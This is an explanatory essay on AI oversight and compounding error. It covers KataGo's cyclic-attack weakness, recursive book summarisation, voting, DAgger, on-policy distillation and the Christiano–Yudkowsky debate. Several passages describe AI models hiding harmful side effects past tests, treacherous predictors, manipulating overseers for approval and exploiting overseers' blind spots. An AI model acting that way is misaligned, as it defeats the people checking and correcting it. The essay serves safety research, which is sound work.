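KataGo's search uses the network both to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. Averaging these evaluations cannot remove an error that they all share. Suppose KataGo is about to lose a ring of stones, but the network gives it a 99% chance of winning in every position before the capture. The average of 4,000 such evaluations is still 99%. The estimate falls only when some simulations reach the capture, which may take a long time if the network gives low probabilities to the moves that lead to it.

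Search helps when a mistake has consequences soon enough. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating a position. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but as visits increased, it weakened sooner than the cyclic attacks did. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same research, KataGo's developer explains that this mistake becomes apparent within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily.

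The developer attributes the cyclic weakness to a lack of training examples, since rings rarely form when KataGo plays itself. Rings also vary in size, in what they enclose and in how many free points surround them, and what the network learns about ordinary groups does not transfer well to them. Both sides in self-play use the same network, so a player that misjudges a ring usually faces an opponent that misjudges it too.

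The overseer therefore shares the trained model's blind spot. The search got it from the network and then produced training targets for the next network, so a close match between the search and the network would not have revealed it.

### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to protect Go programs. The first was already part of KataGo's training. Since December 2022, some of its self-play games had started from positions with rings, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original attacker, but new attackers succeeded against networks trained on these positions.

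For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker, then training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's usual network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They suspected that the original design made large rings hard to recognise.

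The table gives results for cyclic attacks. The attackers and the amounts of search differ from row to row, so the table does not show a trend over time.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice on rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
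| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The nine rounds gave partial protection. With enough search, the final program reliably beat the earlier attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computation, won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The last attacker from the nine rounds remained much more effective as the program searched more, but its training had used 26% as much computation as the program's. Human players see only slight differences between these attacks and find none much harder to defend against than the others.

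The transformer result makes the network's design an unlikely cause. The original attacker had never trained against the transformer, yet it won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against itself may stop exploring. They suggest training against a larger and more varied set of attacks, or against a population of different players. Over their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

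KataGo has continued to improve, and volunteers were still generating games for its training run in 2026. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that added examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. But he considers the research problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of rings, neighbouring groups and free points to cover by hand, and the network does not pick up the general idea from a few examples as people do.

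KataGo has also released its own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a page from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against cyclic attacks. Given how the earlier transformer fared, the new design alone is weak evidence that the vulnerability is fixed.

### A winner decided outside the loop

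The rules of Go decide who won a game, however the network and its search evaluate the positions. AlphaGo Zero relies on the rules throughout training. It trains the network's value to predict the winner of each game, scores the game by the rules whenever a search simulation reaches the end, and uses the results of the 400-game matches to choose which network produces new data.

Yudkowsky uses an imagined Go program to show what happens without such a standard. Its network can run for any number of steps, and its moves improve somewhat the longer it runs. A designer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, runs it for another 200 steps, and trains again on the result. Yudkowsky argues that this need not produce better and better play, even though the original network played to win, because the original may not keep improving as it runs for longer,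 and nothing in the training measures whether a new version plays better or worse. The process can only move the network towards whatever choice of moves it would have reached by itself.

A network trained to match its own search, and never on the results of games, can match the search perfectly without learning to tell who is winning. Suppose the network gives Black a 90% chance of winning in every position. A search that only averages the network's estimates will also return 90%, so training has no error to correct, even though the estimate is the same whoever is winning.

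Christiano and colleagues also note that the search in expert iteration optimises an external objective, which iterated amplification lacks.

Christiano accepts that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he does not consider this a strong objection because he expects people's answers to become good enough eventually. If he is right, a person's long deliberation can serve as the standard, as the rules do in Go, although nobody can look up its result at the end of a training run.

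KataGo's losses show that an outside standard, here the result of the game, does not prevent blind spots, because it corrects only the positions that games reach. But it does make blind spots much easier to find and repair. Wang and colleagues knew their attack worked because it won, and KataGo's developers could add the positions to training because they knew which side should win. If a model exploited a human overseer's blind spot, the overseer would give it a high score, and someone would have to notice that the score was wrong before anyone could fix the problem.

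## Summarising books in stages and how errors build up

People have to judge a summary of a novel, because there are no rules to score it, as in Go, and no known answer, as in the 2018 puzzles. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 language models to summarise whole books, most of them fiction.

Labellers, the people who judged the summaries, needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to summarise it, which is far too slow for training. The researchers therefore split each book into small parts, so that a labeller could judge one summary in minutes without reading the rest of the book.

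### A tree of summaries

A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This continued until a single summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages, about 20 summaries of summaries, and usually two further levels above those. Each summary was generally a fifth to a tenth as long as its input. The input also included summaries of earlier parts of the book to help the model follow the story.

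The method is a form of iterated amplification in which a program always divides the task the same way. The amplified overseer is a labeller who reads the model's short summaries instead of the book, and the trained model learns from the labeller's judgements.

Labellers first wrote summaries for the summariser to imitate. The summariser then wrote two summaries of the same text, and a labeller chose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept the summariser from drifting too far from the version trained by imitation. Labellers judged each summary relative to its length, partly because the summariser might otherwise have learned to write the longest summaries allowed.

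The researchers treated every summary in the tree as a separate task with its own reward, so a poor summary of the whole book did not lower the reward for the passage summaries that caused it. Training began with the opening passages of each book, then added the first summary above them, and finally covered the whole tree.

Reward training made better use of human work once the model was reasonably good. On opening passages, a model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data for each model, the one trained with comparisons was significantly better. Labellers also made comparisons about three times as fast as they wrote summaries.

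Reinforcement learning also produced odd habits. At one point the model strongly favoured summaries that began by saying a character "reflects". The researchers therefore started each new reinforcement learning run from the latest imitation-trained model, so that habits from the previous run did not carry over.

### Scores for whole books

The researchers tested the finished models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in the training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries of the same book was better.

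The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored a 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 on just over 15%. Some human summaries received the same scores, but the model's summaries were much worse on average. They often read like lists of events, and they mixed up characters or left out the main point. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on imitation alone in this model, but helped less in one with 6 billion parameters.

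Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to mistakes that accumulate from one level to the next. For example, the model was given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which somebody asks for a character's hand, and it reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance.

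A labeller higher up the tree had little chance of catching such a mistake. Labellers were told to judge each summary against its direct input, a set of lower-level summaries, and not against the book. If that input wrongly reports a marriage proposal, a summary that repeats the claim counts as accurate. Omissions also pass upwards. Small signs of growing resentment between two characters may be too minor for any chapter summary, even if the resentment is a main theme of the book.

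Wu and colleagues thought that letting labellers and models consult the original text might have helped. They decided against it because their models could read only about 2,000 tokens at once, and because it would have complicated the software and made the labellers' work harder.

Training in rounds caused a second difficulty. Whenever the model changed, the summaries it passed upwards changed too, so the higher levels received inputs unlike those they had trained on. More training on passages alone generally led to better-rated summaries one level up, although the researchers did not measure this systematically.

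Training on the higher levels brought no clear benefit. A model trained only on the first part of each tree did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. The last large model trained on full trees was worse than its predecessor at every level. This may be because labellers agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, which made the training signal noisier. But Wu and colleagues could not explain the decline and could not rule out a software bug or bad luck.

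The experiment left out the last step of iterated amplification, in which a single model would learn to summarise a book directly. The trained system still builds a tree of summaries for each new book, so a person can trace a false claim back to the passage where it began.

### How a 1% error can grow

*Compounding error* is error that grows because later steps or rounds build on earlier mistakes. The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose an overseer answers each question by asking the current model four subquestions, and a single wrong subanswer spoils the result. A new model then learns to copy the overseer, which adds errors on another 1% of questions. If $e_n$ is the share of questions that the $n$th model gets wrong, then

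$$e_{n+1} = 1 - (1 - e_n)^4 + 0.01.$$

If the first model is wrong on 1% of questions, the second is wrong on 4.9%, the third on 19% and the fourth on 59%.

Suppose the overseer asks three copies of the model each subquestion and takes the majority answer. If the copies make mistakes independently and each is wrong with probability $e$, the majority is wrong with probability $3e^2 - 2e^3$. The model's error then settles near 1.2%. Almost all of that is the 1% that each round of copying adds, because the vote removes only errors inherited from the previous model.

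If the copies share all their mistakes, the error grows exactly as it would without a vote. Voting is also less effective when they share only some. The last column of the table assumes that one mistake in five is common to all copies and that the rest are independent.

| Model | No vote, or all mistakes shared | Vote of three, independent mistakes | Vote of three, one mistake in five shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
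| First | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Second | 4.9% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Third | 19% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Fourth | 59% | 1.2% | 3.8% |

The error in the last column grows slowly at first but exceeds 50% by the tenth model. Three independent votes are not always enough to prevent this. If each round of copying added 3% instead of 1%, it would add errors faster than the vote could correct them, and the model would eventually be wrong on most questions.

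A real overseer may do better than this, because it can notice when a subanswer makes no sense. For example, the program in the 2018 experiment returned a question mark when the replies were inconsistent. But an overseer can only catch mistakes that look wrong given the information it has. A summary that wrongly reports a marriage proposal in a Jane Austen novel would still look plausible.

### Reliability amplification

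Christiano's plan for iterated amplification includes a step to reduce errors, which he calls *reliability amplification*. Combining many copies of a model makes the overseer more capable, but also less reliable if one bad copy can spoil the result. Over many rounds, even a tiny failure rate could grow to nearly 100%. Reliability amplification gives up some of the added capability to make failures rarer.

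In Christiano's basic scheme, three copies discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and each then votes for all the proposals it approves of. Suppose 1% of copies are bad. Exactly one of the three will be bad in about 3% of cases, and two or more will be bad rarely enough to ignore for now. When one copy is bad, choosing a proposal at random would pick the bad one a third of the time, so the overall failure rate would still be about 1%. The scheme improves on this if good copies recognise good answers at least somewhat better than chance, and repeating the procedure can turn a small advantage into a large one.

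Engineers can correct errors by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result, because every correct run gives the same number. Many questions have more than one good answer, so voting works less well for them. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy choosing at random. Three copies will usually give three different answers, and if the good copies cannot tell which proposals are good, no vote can push the failure rate below 1%.

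Long projects are harder still. Three copies might have three different plans, and a vote on the first action commits them to one copy's plan. If that copy later fails, the other two may be unable to continue it. They would need to agree on a plan that any of them could carry out. The copies also need roughly equal ability, since a much more capable copy could deliberately mislead the others into a bad answer. Finally, the discussion uses time that each copy could have spent on the question.

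The whole programme works only if each round adds more capability than the reliability step takes away. Christiano thought this plausible but far from certain.

Training by reward already has some protection against random failures. If an overseer scores answers from 0 to 1 and fails at random 1% of the time, the average score of a terrible answer can rise by no more than 0.01, so training still steers the policy away from that answer. This protection disappears when the overseer makes the same mistake every time it sees a particular answer.

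### A million steps without a mistake

Voting worked extremely well on one long task, the Towers of Hanoi, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575.

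In earlier tests in 2025, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the researchers added more. Another study found that models failed at tasks with many steps even when the prompt gave them a correct plan. Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal on such tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right will typically make its first mistake after about 100 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right will last for about 1,000, which is still far short of a million.

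Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which became the input for the next call. For each move, the system kept collecting replies until one answer had three more votes than any other.

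If a single reply is correct with probability $p$ and all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case, the chance that the correct answer is first to lead by $k$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If one reply in 1,000 is wrong, a run without voting would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong decision to about one in a billion per move, so the chance of completing all the moves without a mistake is about 99.9%. Longer tasks need only slightly more voting, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The actual run solved the puzzle without an error.

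These calculations assume that the replies fail independently. To check this, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, some moves were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

The system reduced these shared mistakes by discarding any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. An earlier version had tried to repair badly formatted replies, and the first two votes were then both wrong on more moves.

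The small size of the steps also mattered. If the copies had voted on blocks of 10,000 moves, again with one error per 1,000 moves, only about one attempt in 22,000 would have been entirely correct. The system would have needed a huge number of attempts before two correct ones matched. Voting on single moves avoids this because nearly every reply is correct and all the correct replies are identical.

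Few tasks are this convenient. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the steps, and tested only whether the model could carry out a known plan. They also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, using a version in which models decide how to split up the task themselves. They say it is still unclear how many important problems can be broken into such small steps.

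Book summaries lack most of the properties that made voting work. Two good summaries of a chapter will almost never match word for word, so the system would need another way to decide whether they agree. The copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. The passage from *Pride and Prejudice* is misleading when read alone, and every copy that reads it alone sees the same text. More votes would not help, but showing the copies the rest of the chapter might.

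The Hanoi system chose each move by a vote over at least three replies. A model trained to produce the same moves in a single attempt would lose the protection of voting and make copying errors of its own.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model can also compound its errors within a single task, because each action changes the situation it faces next. Suppose a program learns to drive by copying a careful person who always stays in the middle of the road. If the program drifts towards the edge, it has no examples of how to get back, since the person never went there. This makes it more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the examples it learned from.

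Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the learner makes a mistake in a situation the expert would encounter, and let $T$ be the number of steps in the task. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the learner would make $T\epsilon$ of them on average. But if one mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, each of the $T$ steps carries a risk of about $\epsilon$ of causing up to $T$ further mistakes. The expected number can then be as high as

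$$T^2\epsilon.$$

When errors build up, a 100-step task with an error rate of 0.1% per step can have as many as 10 mistakes per attempt instead of 0.1. Doubling the length of the task can quadruple the number of mistakes.

The remedy is to let the learner make mistakes during training and have the expert correct them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

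1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains to copy the expert's actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation the learner reached.
3. The learner trains again on all the examples collected so far.
4. The last two steps repeat, so the examples come to cover the situations that the learner actually gets into.

They tested it on a racing game, on *Super Mario Bros.* and on reading handwritten words. Their proof bounds the learner's extra cost compared with the expert by roughly

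$$uT\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches. The number $u$ is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A driver who has drifted can steer back within a few seconds, so $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But if not even the expert can recover, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is again proportional to the square of the length.

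Many mistakes in the book-summary tree cannot be fixed at higher levels. Once a passage summary has left out an important event, even a perfect writer at the next level cannot put it back, because they do not have the book. Under the same rules, correcting the model on its own higher-level inputs would teach it to write the best summary it can from bad ones, but would not restore what they left out.

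For many years researchers thought that plain copying led to squared growth in errors. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that errors can grow more slowly. Its analysis covers learners trained with the *logarithmic loss*, which is normally used for language models and heavily penalises giving a low probability to what the expert did. The proof limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the task, rather than adding up a risk for every step.

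The result is strongest when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner uses a single policy for every step. The number of demonstrations needed for a given level of performance then grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square. If the total reward for a task is capped regardless of length, the number need not grow with length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the learner worse relative to the expert. The results for language models were similar but less clear.

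For experts who act partly at random, squared growth can still be unavoidable unless a condition much like the ability to recover from mistakes holds. The main analysis also assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly, which a small model trained from an amplified overseer usually cannot do. Foster and colleagues accept that correcting a learner on its own attempts may help in practice for reasons their theory does not capture.

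### Correcting language models on their own text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text it continues from. If it trains only on a teacher's writing, it gets no examples of how to continue from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the same compounding error that Ross and Bagnell found. When a student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, its writing moves further and further from the text it trained on.

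*On-policy distillation* is the current form of the DAgger remedy. As *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the student writes its own answer, and the teacher then supplies the probability it would have given to each token. If the student gave token $y_t$ the probability $\pi_S(y_t)$ and the teacher gives it $\pi_T(y_t)$, the student's reward for that token is

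$$\log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t).$$

If the student gives a word 50% probability and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is about −2.3, and the student becomes less likely to write that word there. The student receives this feedback at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for the whole answer.

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 on-policy distillation had become a core part of training for reasoning models, including Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5. Such methods give better results than training on a fixed set of teacher outputs, but *DistillLens* (2026) reports that training is usually slower because the student has to keep writing new text.

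Armandpour and colleagues also measured how useful the teacher's feedback is. At many points in a student's answer, they generated continuations to find which next tokens most often led to correct answers. They then compared the direction in which the teacher pushed the student with the direction that would most improve its chance of answering correctly. A score of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

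For a student with 1.7 billion parameters answering true-or-false questions, the average score was 0.058 on attempts that ended in a wrong answer and 0.001 on those that ended in a right one. The feedback was therefore most useful after the student had gone wrong, which is when it is needed according to the theory of compounding error. But both scores are close to zero, and much of the feedback concerned style, such as whether to write "four" or "4".

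The teacher also has limited power to introduce new ideas, because the size of each adjustment depends on how likely the student already was to choose the token. The method can strengthen a continuation that the student sometimes produces but can do little for one that it almost never produces. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that success requires the teacher and student to have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher to have abilities that are new to the student.

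Long answers can make the teacher's feedback less reliable. Fu, Huang and colleagues note that this feedback has to remain informative on text that the student began. The further the student's answer departs from anything the teacher would write, the less reliable the teacher's probabilities become. *On-Policy Distillation: Promise, Pitfalls, and Prospects*, a researcher's blog post, lists this loss of coverage over long answers among the method's main pitfalls. It corresponds to the case in DAgger where the expert does not know how to recover.

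The effort needed to produce corrections also matters. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to a search system that looks for several documents in turn. Each query includes the passages found so far, so a wrong passage affects all the later searches. Corrections take no extra work here, because a list of the right documents already shows what the system should have chosen in every situation. An amplified overseer would have to work out each correction, and work out more whenever the student changed enough to make new kinds of mistakes.

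Wu and colleagues raised a similar possibility for book summaries. They trained their model on trees of summaries generated in advance, sometimes with older models. They asked whether it would be better to generate each tree with the current model during training, so that training at the higher levels would use the inputs the model would receive in practice.

### Training repeatedly on model outputs

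Fresh human data can also stop errors from building up over rounds. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies a model that repeatedly trains on a growing dataset. In each round, people label $m$ new examples, the latest model labels another $k$, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. This could happen to an image-tagging model whose developers kept gathering training data from the internet, where some users had tagged their photographs by hand and others had used the model.

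Taori and Hashimoto track how far some bias of the model drifts from its level in the original human data. If each round of training adds a bias of at most $\delta$, the total drift never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta,$$

however many rounds take place. Suppose people label one new example in five and $\delta$ is 1%. The drift then stays below 5%. In the long run, 80% of the data carries the previous model's bias, so each new model inherits at most 80% of the old drift and adds 1%. At 5%, the inherited part is 4% and the total stays where it is.

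Error builds up differently in the illustration with four subquestions because each model inherits about four times the previous model's error, instead of 80% of it. The total levels off if each model inherits less error than the previous model had, but if it inherits more, the total keeps growing until most answers are wrong. Without any new human labels, $m$ is zero and the formula gives no limit.

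The bound relies on an assumption called *uniform faithfulness*, which requires that a model's bias stay within $\delta$ of the bias in its training data, whatever labels that data contains. Some ordinary models violate it. Suppose two-thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely label will call all of them nurses. If it labels as many new photographs as the dataset already holds, and these are added to the dataset, the share labelled as nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that randomly labels two-thirds of the new photographs as nurses is wrong more often but keeps the share at 67%.

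The experiments followed this pattern. Bias stayed stable in a simple image-classification task, where the models were faithful to their data. In a task of describing who was doing what in a picture, the models were much less faithful, and gender bias increased rapidly. Language models became more toxic and repetitive over the rounds, but much less so when they sampled text at random than when they searched for the most probable text.

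The theory also assumes that the inputs never change and only the labels drift, as when people keep uploading the same kinds of photographs. Iterated amplification violates this assumption because the subquestions depend on how the overseer breaks problems down, and each subanswer can affect what the overseer asks next. In the 2018 experiment, new data from the expert could correct X only through H′, the model that imitated the expert.

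## The Christiano and Yudkowsky exchange on imperfect imitation

Voting can remove mistakes that copies make independently, but some mistakes matter much more than others. In 2018 Yudkowsky published a critique of iterated amplification, with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. Much of the exchange is about which errors in a copy are dangerous.

Yudkowsky grants that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, though he doesn't think this is true of a model trained to maximise the person's approval. Since a real imitation will be inexact, he asks how quickly the guarantee of trustworthiness weakens as the imitation gets less accurate.

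A reader later restated Yudkowsky's objection, saying that the biggest risk comes from errors in copying a person, even random ones, rather than from the person being untrustworthy. Yudkowsky said this was close to his view. This suggests he considered the training gap more dangerous than the overseer gap.

### A program that does what it should, and something else

Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. The developer can easily test the program on scrambled cubes and reward the model for programs that solve them in few moves. But the model might write a program that solves every cube and also manipulates the computer's memory to emit mobile phone signals, which the test would not reveal.

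Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. X is the property the developer can check, here solving the cube. The developer wants a program made only for X, with no hidden side effect Y, but nobody can write a simple reward for the absence of every possible Y. A careful team therefore has more problems to solve before training than a careless team, which can train on the test for X straight away. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that problems of this kind would together add two years to a project.

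Exact imitation avoids the problem, because a copy of someone who would not hide a transmitter would not hide one either. Yudkowsky said this was why Christiano's work still excited him.

### Three kinds of imperfect copy

Yudkowsky considers three ways in which a copy could fall short.

Yudkowsky expects the safety guarantee of perfect imitation to disappear quickly if a model's output is only numerically close to a person's and something intelligent chooses where the differences fall. For example, a model might reproduce all but 20 lines of a person's 10,000-line program. It would be 99.8% accurate, but those 20 lines might be enough to hide something harmful.

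The copy might instead be the same person with an IQ five points lower. Yudkowsky considers this fairly safe, since a slightly less intelligent Christiano would be no more likely to hide a transmitter. But his verdict applies only if the developers know that there is no other difference.

Finally, a human tester might be unable to tell the copy from the person. Yudkowsky thinks there is then no guarantee against any side effect that people cannot detect, and many of those could be lethal.

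The only inexact copy of a person that Yudkowsky considers safe is the same person with a few IQ points missing. Developers can measure how close two outputs are and ask people to tell a copy from the original, but they have no test to certify that a copy is inexact only in this way.

### Why exact copying is so demanding

Yudkowsky argues that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. Building a Go program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, is easier than building one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. People are much more intelligent than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper.

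He concludes that an AI able to imitate a person perfectly would have to be superintelligent. Developers might then face dangerous AI well before they could build a perfect imitator. They would also need a powerful AI, which they would have no reason to trust yet, to learn the imitation. Accepting a less exact copy makes the task easier but brings back the X-and-only-X problem.

In an earlier version of his plan, Christiano proposed a way to get faithful imitation from untrusted AIs. Developers would train a million different predictors of human behaviour, hoping that at least one aimed only to predict accurately. Where the predictors disagreed, the developers would check what a real person did and drop those that had predicted badly.

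Yudkowsky estimated how much checking this would take. Suppose an amplified overseer passes a quadrillion messages between its parts, and false versions of a billion of them could corrupt the result. A treacherous predictor then has to move only about a millionth of its probability from true messages to false ones. After $N$ checks, the odds that it is the faithful one have fallen by a factor of

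$$(1 - 10^{-6})^N \approx e^{-N/1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it takes about seven million checks. Yudkowsky doubled that number because, among a million predictors, some would gain an advantage through lucky bets. Each check requires a person to think for a day, so even seven million would take about 19,000 years of human work.

Christiano replied that a cleverer procedure would probably need only a small, fixed number of checks for each bad predictor. By then he had become pessimistic, for other reasons, about using large groups of predictors.

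### Conditions for copies of copies

Iterated amplification also needs copies of copies. Yudkowsky calls a copy with some degree of error $D$ a D-imitation. A model that copies an overseer made of D-imitations, with a further error of $D$, is a DD-imitation. He said he would start to take a practical interest in the plan if he believed four things:

- Developers could build AIs able to learn both kinds of imitation before somebody else's unsafe AI caused a catastrophe.
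- Both kinds would reliably preserve the goodness of the people they imitate, despite the errors.
- Many imitations working together could do something decisive about the danger from AI, and the goodness of the parts would make the whole behave well.
- Developers could either trust the AI that learns the imitation or get faithful imitations from AIs they did not trust. They would need to do this with about 100 trustworthy people, and with a slowdown of about 20 times instead of a million.

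Christiano was stricter about the slowdown. He thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly ruin the plan, because less careful projects would get ahead.

### Copies that fail harmlessly

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his plan did not rely on it. He also did not claim that every system built from safe parts is safe. He thought the danger came from particular kinds of optimisation, in which a system searches for actions that serve a harmful goal. His plan was to start with weak agents that do not search this way, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing that kind of search, and repeat.

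Copies trained this way could "mess up all over the place" and might be too incompetent to be useful. But Christiano wants to ensure that even a much duller copy is safe, which extends Yudkowsky's case of the slightly duller person. The exact differences between the copy and the person then no longer matter, provided the copy does no harmful optimisation.

Yudkowsky doubted that developers could rely on this. He thought that even a good imitation of a person with an IQ of 90, thinking for one day, would require an AI capable of slipping "all kinds of shenanigans" past its developers. He also thought that a much more intelligent system trained to win such people's approval would probably learn to manipulate them. Christiano accepted that safe agents can together carry out unsafe optimisation. He thought the real disagreement was about whether difficult thinking can be divided into parts without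 unsafe optimisation, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would help resolve it.

Christiano's answer to hidden side effects begins with *informed oversight*, in which the overseer has access to the model's information about its own action. For example, an overseer may want original paintings but be unable to recognise plagiarism. A model can then earn a high score by copying an obscure painting, because the overseer lacks the information that it was copied. Christiano suggests using an overseer more intelligent than the model and giving it insight into the model's reasoning. A second model that shares weights with the first could, for instance, explain the first one's actions.

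Rewarding an agent for explaining its actions is not enough to make the explanations honest. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses a proposal to reward an agent for the overseer's rating of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. This fails when a good explanation lowers the rating. If the overseer gives the plagiarised painting 8 points without an explanation and 2 with one, the agent gains from explaining honestly only if the bonus is more than 6 points.

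### Training for the worst case

An overseer can recognise a bad action only if it sees one, and a model might misbehave only on inputs that never occur in training. Christiano therefore wants training to target worst-case performance as well as average performance. He is more concerned about *malign* failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something harmful, than about ordinary incompetence. In 2018 he discussed three methods for improving worst-case performance.

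In adversarial training, people or another model look for inputs that cause a model to fail seriously, and developers train the model on those inputs. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes an attempt to do this with a filter meant to block text in which someone gets injured. People used a software tool to help them search for the filter's failures.

Some failures may remain however long the search runs. Christiano imagines that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year of searching would then find only about eight more failures than a day of searching, and a deployed system could run into many that the search had missed. The Go programs in the nine-round defence had a similar problem, since each new attacker could still find a weakness.

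Verification would instead prove mathematically that no input leads to bad behaviour. The proof needs an exact definition of bad behaviour, which nobody has, so Christiano suggests using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the definition. Verification could then help distil that model into a fast one that is also reliable.

The third method is to look inside the model. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. Behavioural tests would suggest that the humans always solve whatever they are given, but an alien who could read their minds might learn that they cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise.

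Christiano argues that a model's machinery becomes intelligent only by doing something useful in training. So if a model can misbehave intelligently, the machinery responsible should be active on training examples, where developers can study it. But he warns that repeatedly training away the failures they see might leave only those they cannot understand.

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Christiano's distinction between two requirements. The model must perform well on average, and it must also behave acceptably in every case, because a high average cannot make up for a catastrophe. Christiano named worst-case performance as one of the most likely reasons that safely training systems like today's might be impossible.

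### Can a system repair its own errors?

Christiano also thinks some errors will shrink over repeated rounds. His 2017 essay *Corrigibility* describes a *corrigible* AI as one that helps people notice and fix mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

Suppose an AI has learned slightly wrong values and helps build its successor. If it pursues its own values, it will pass on the error, and the successor may add another. A corrigible AI instead wants its successor to serve the overseer's preferences, even though it does not know exactly what they are. It knows the overseer would want a more accurate successor, so it tries to build one.

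Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because a small step to the side matters little in a ravine. Similarly, engineers can fix most bad software updates on a space probe as long as the probe can still receive new ones by radio, but an update that disables the receiver is permanent.

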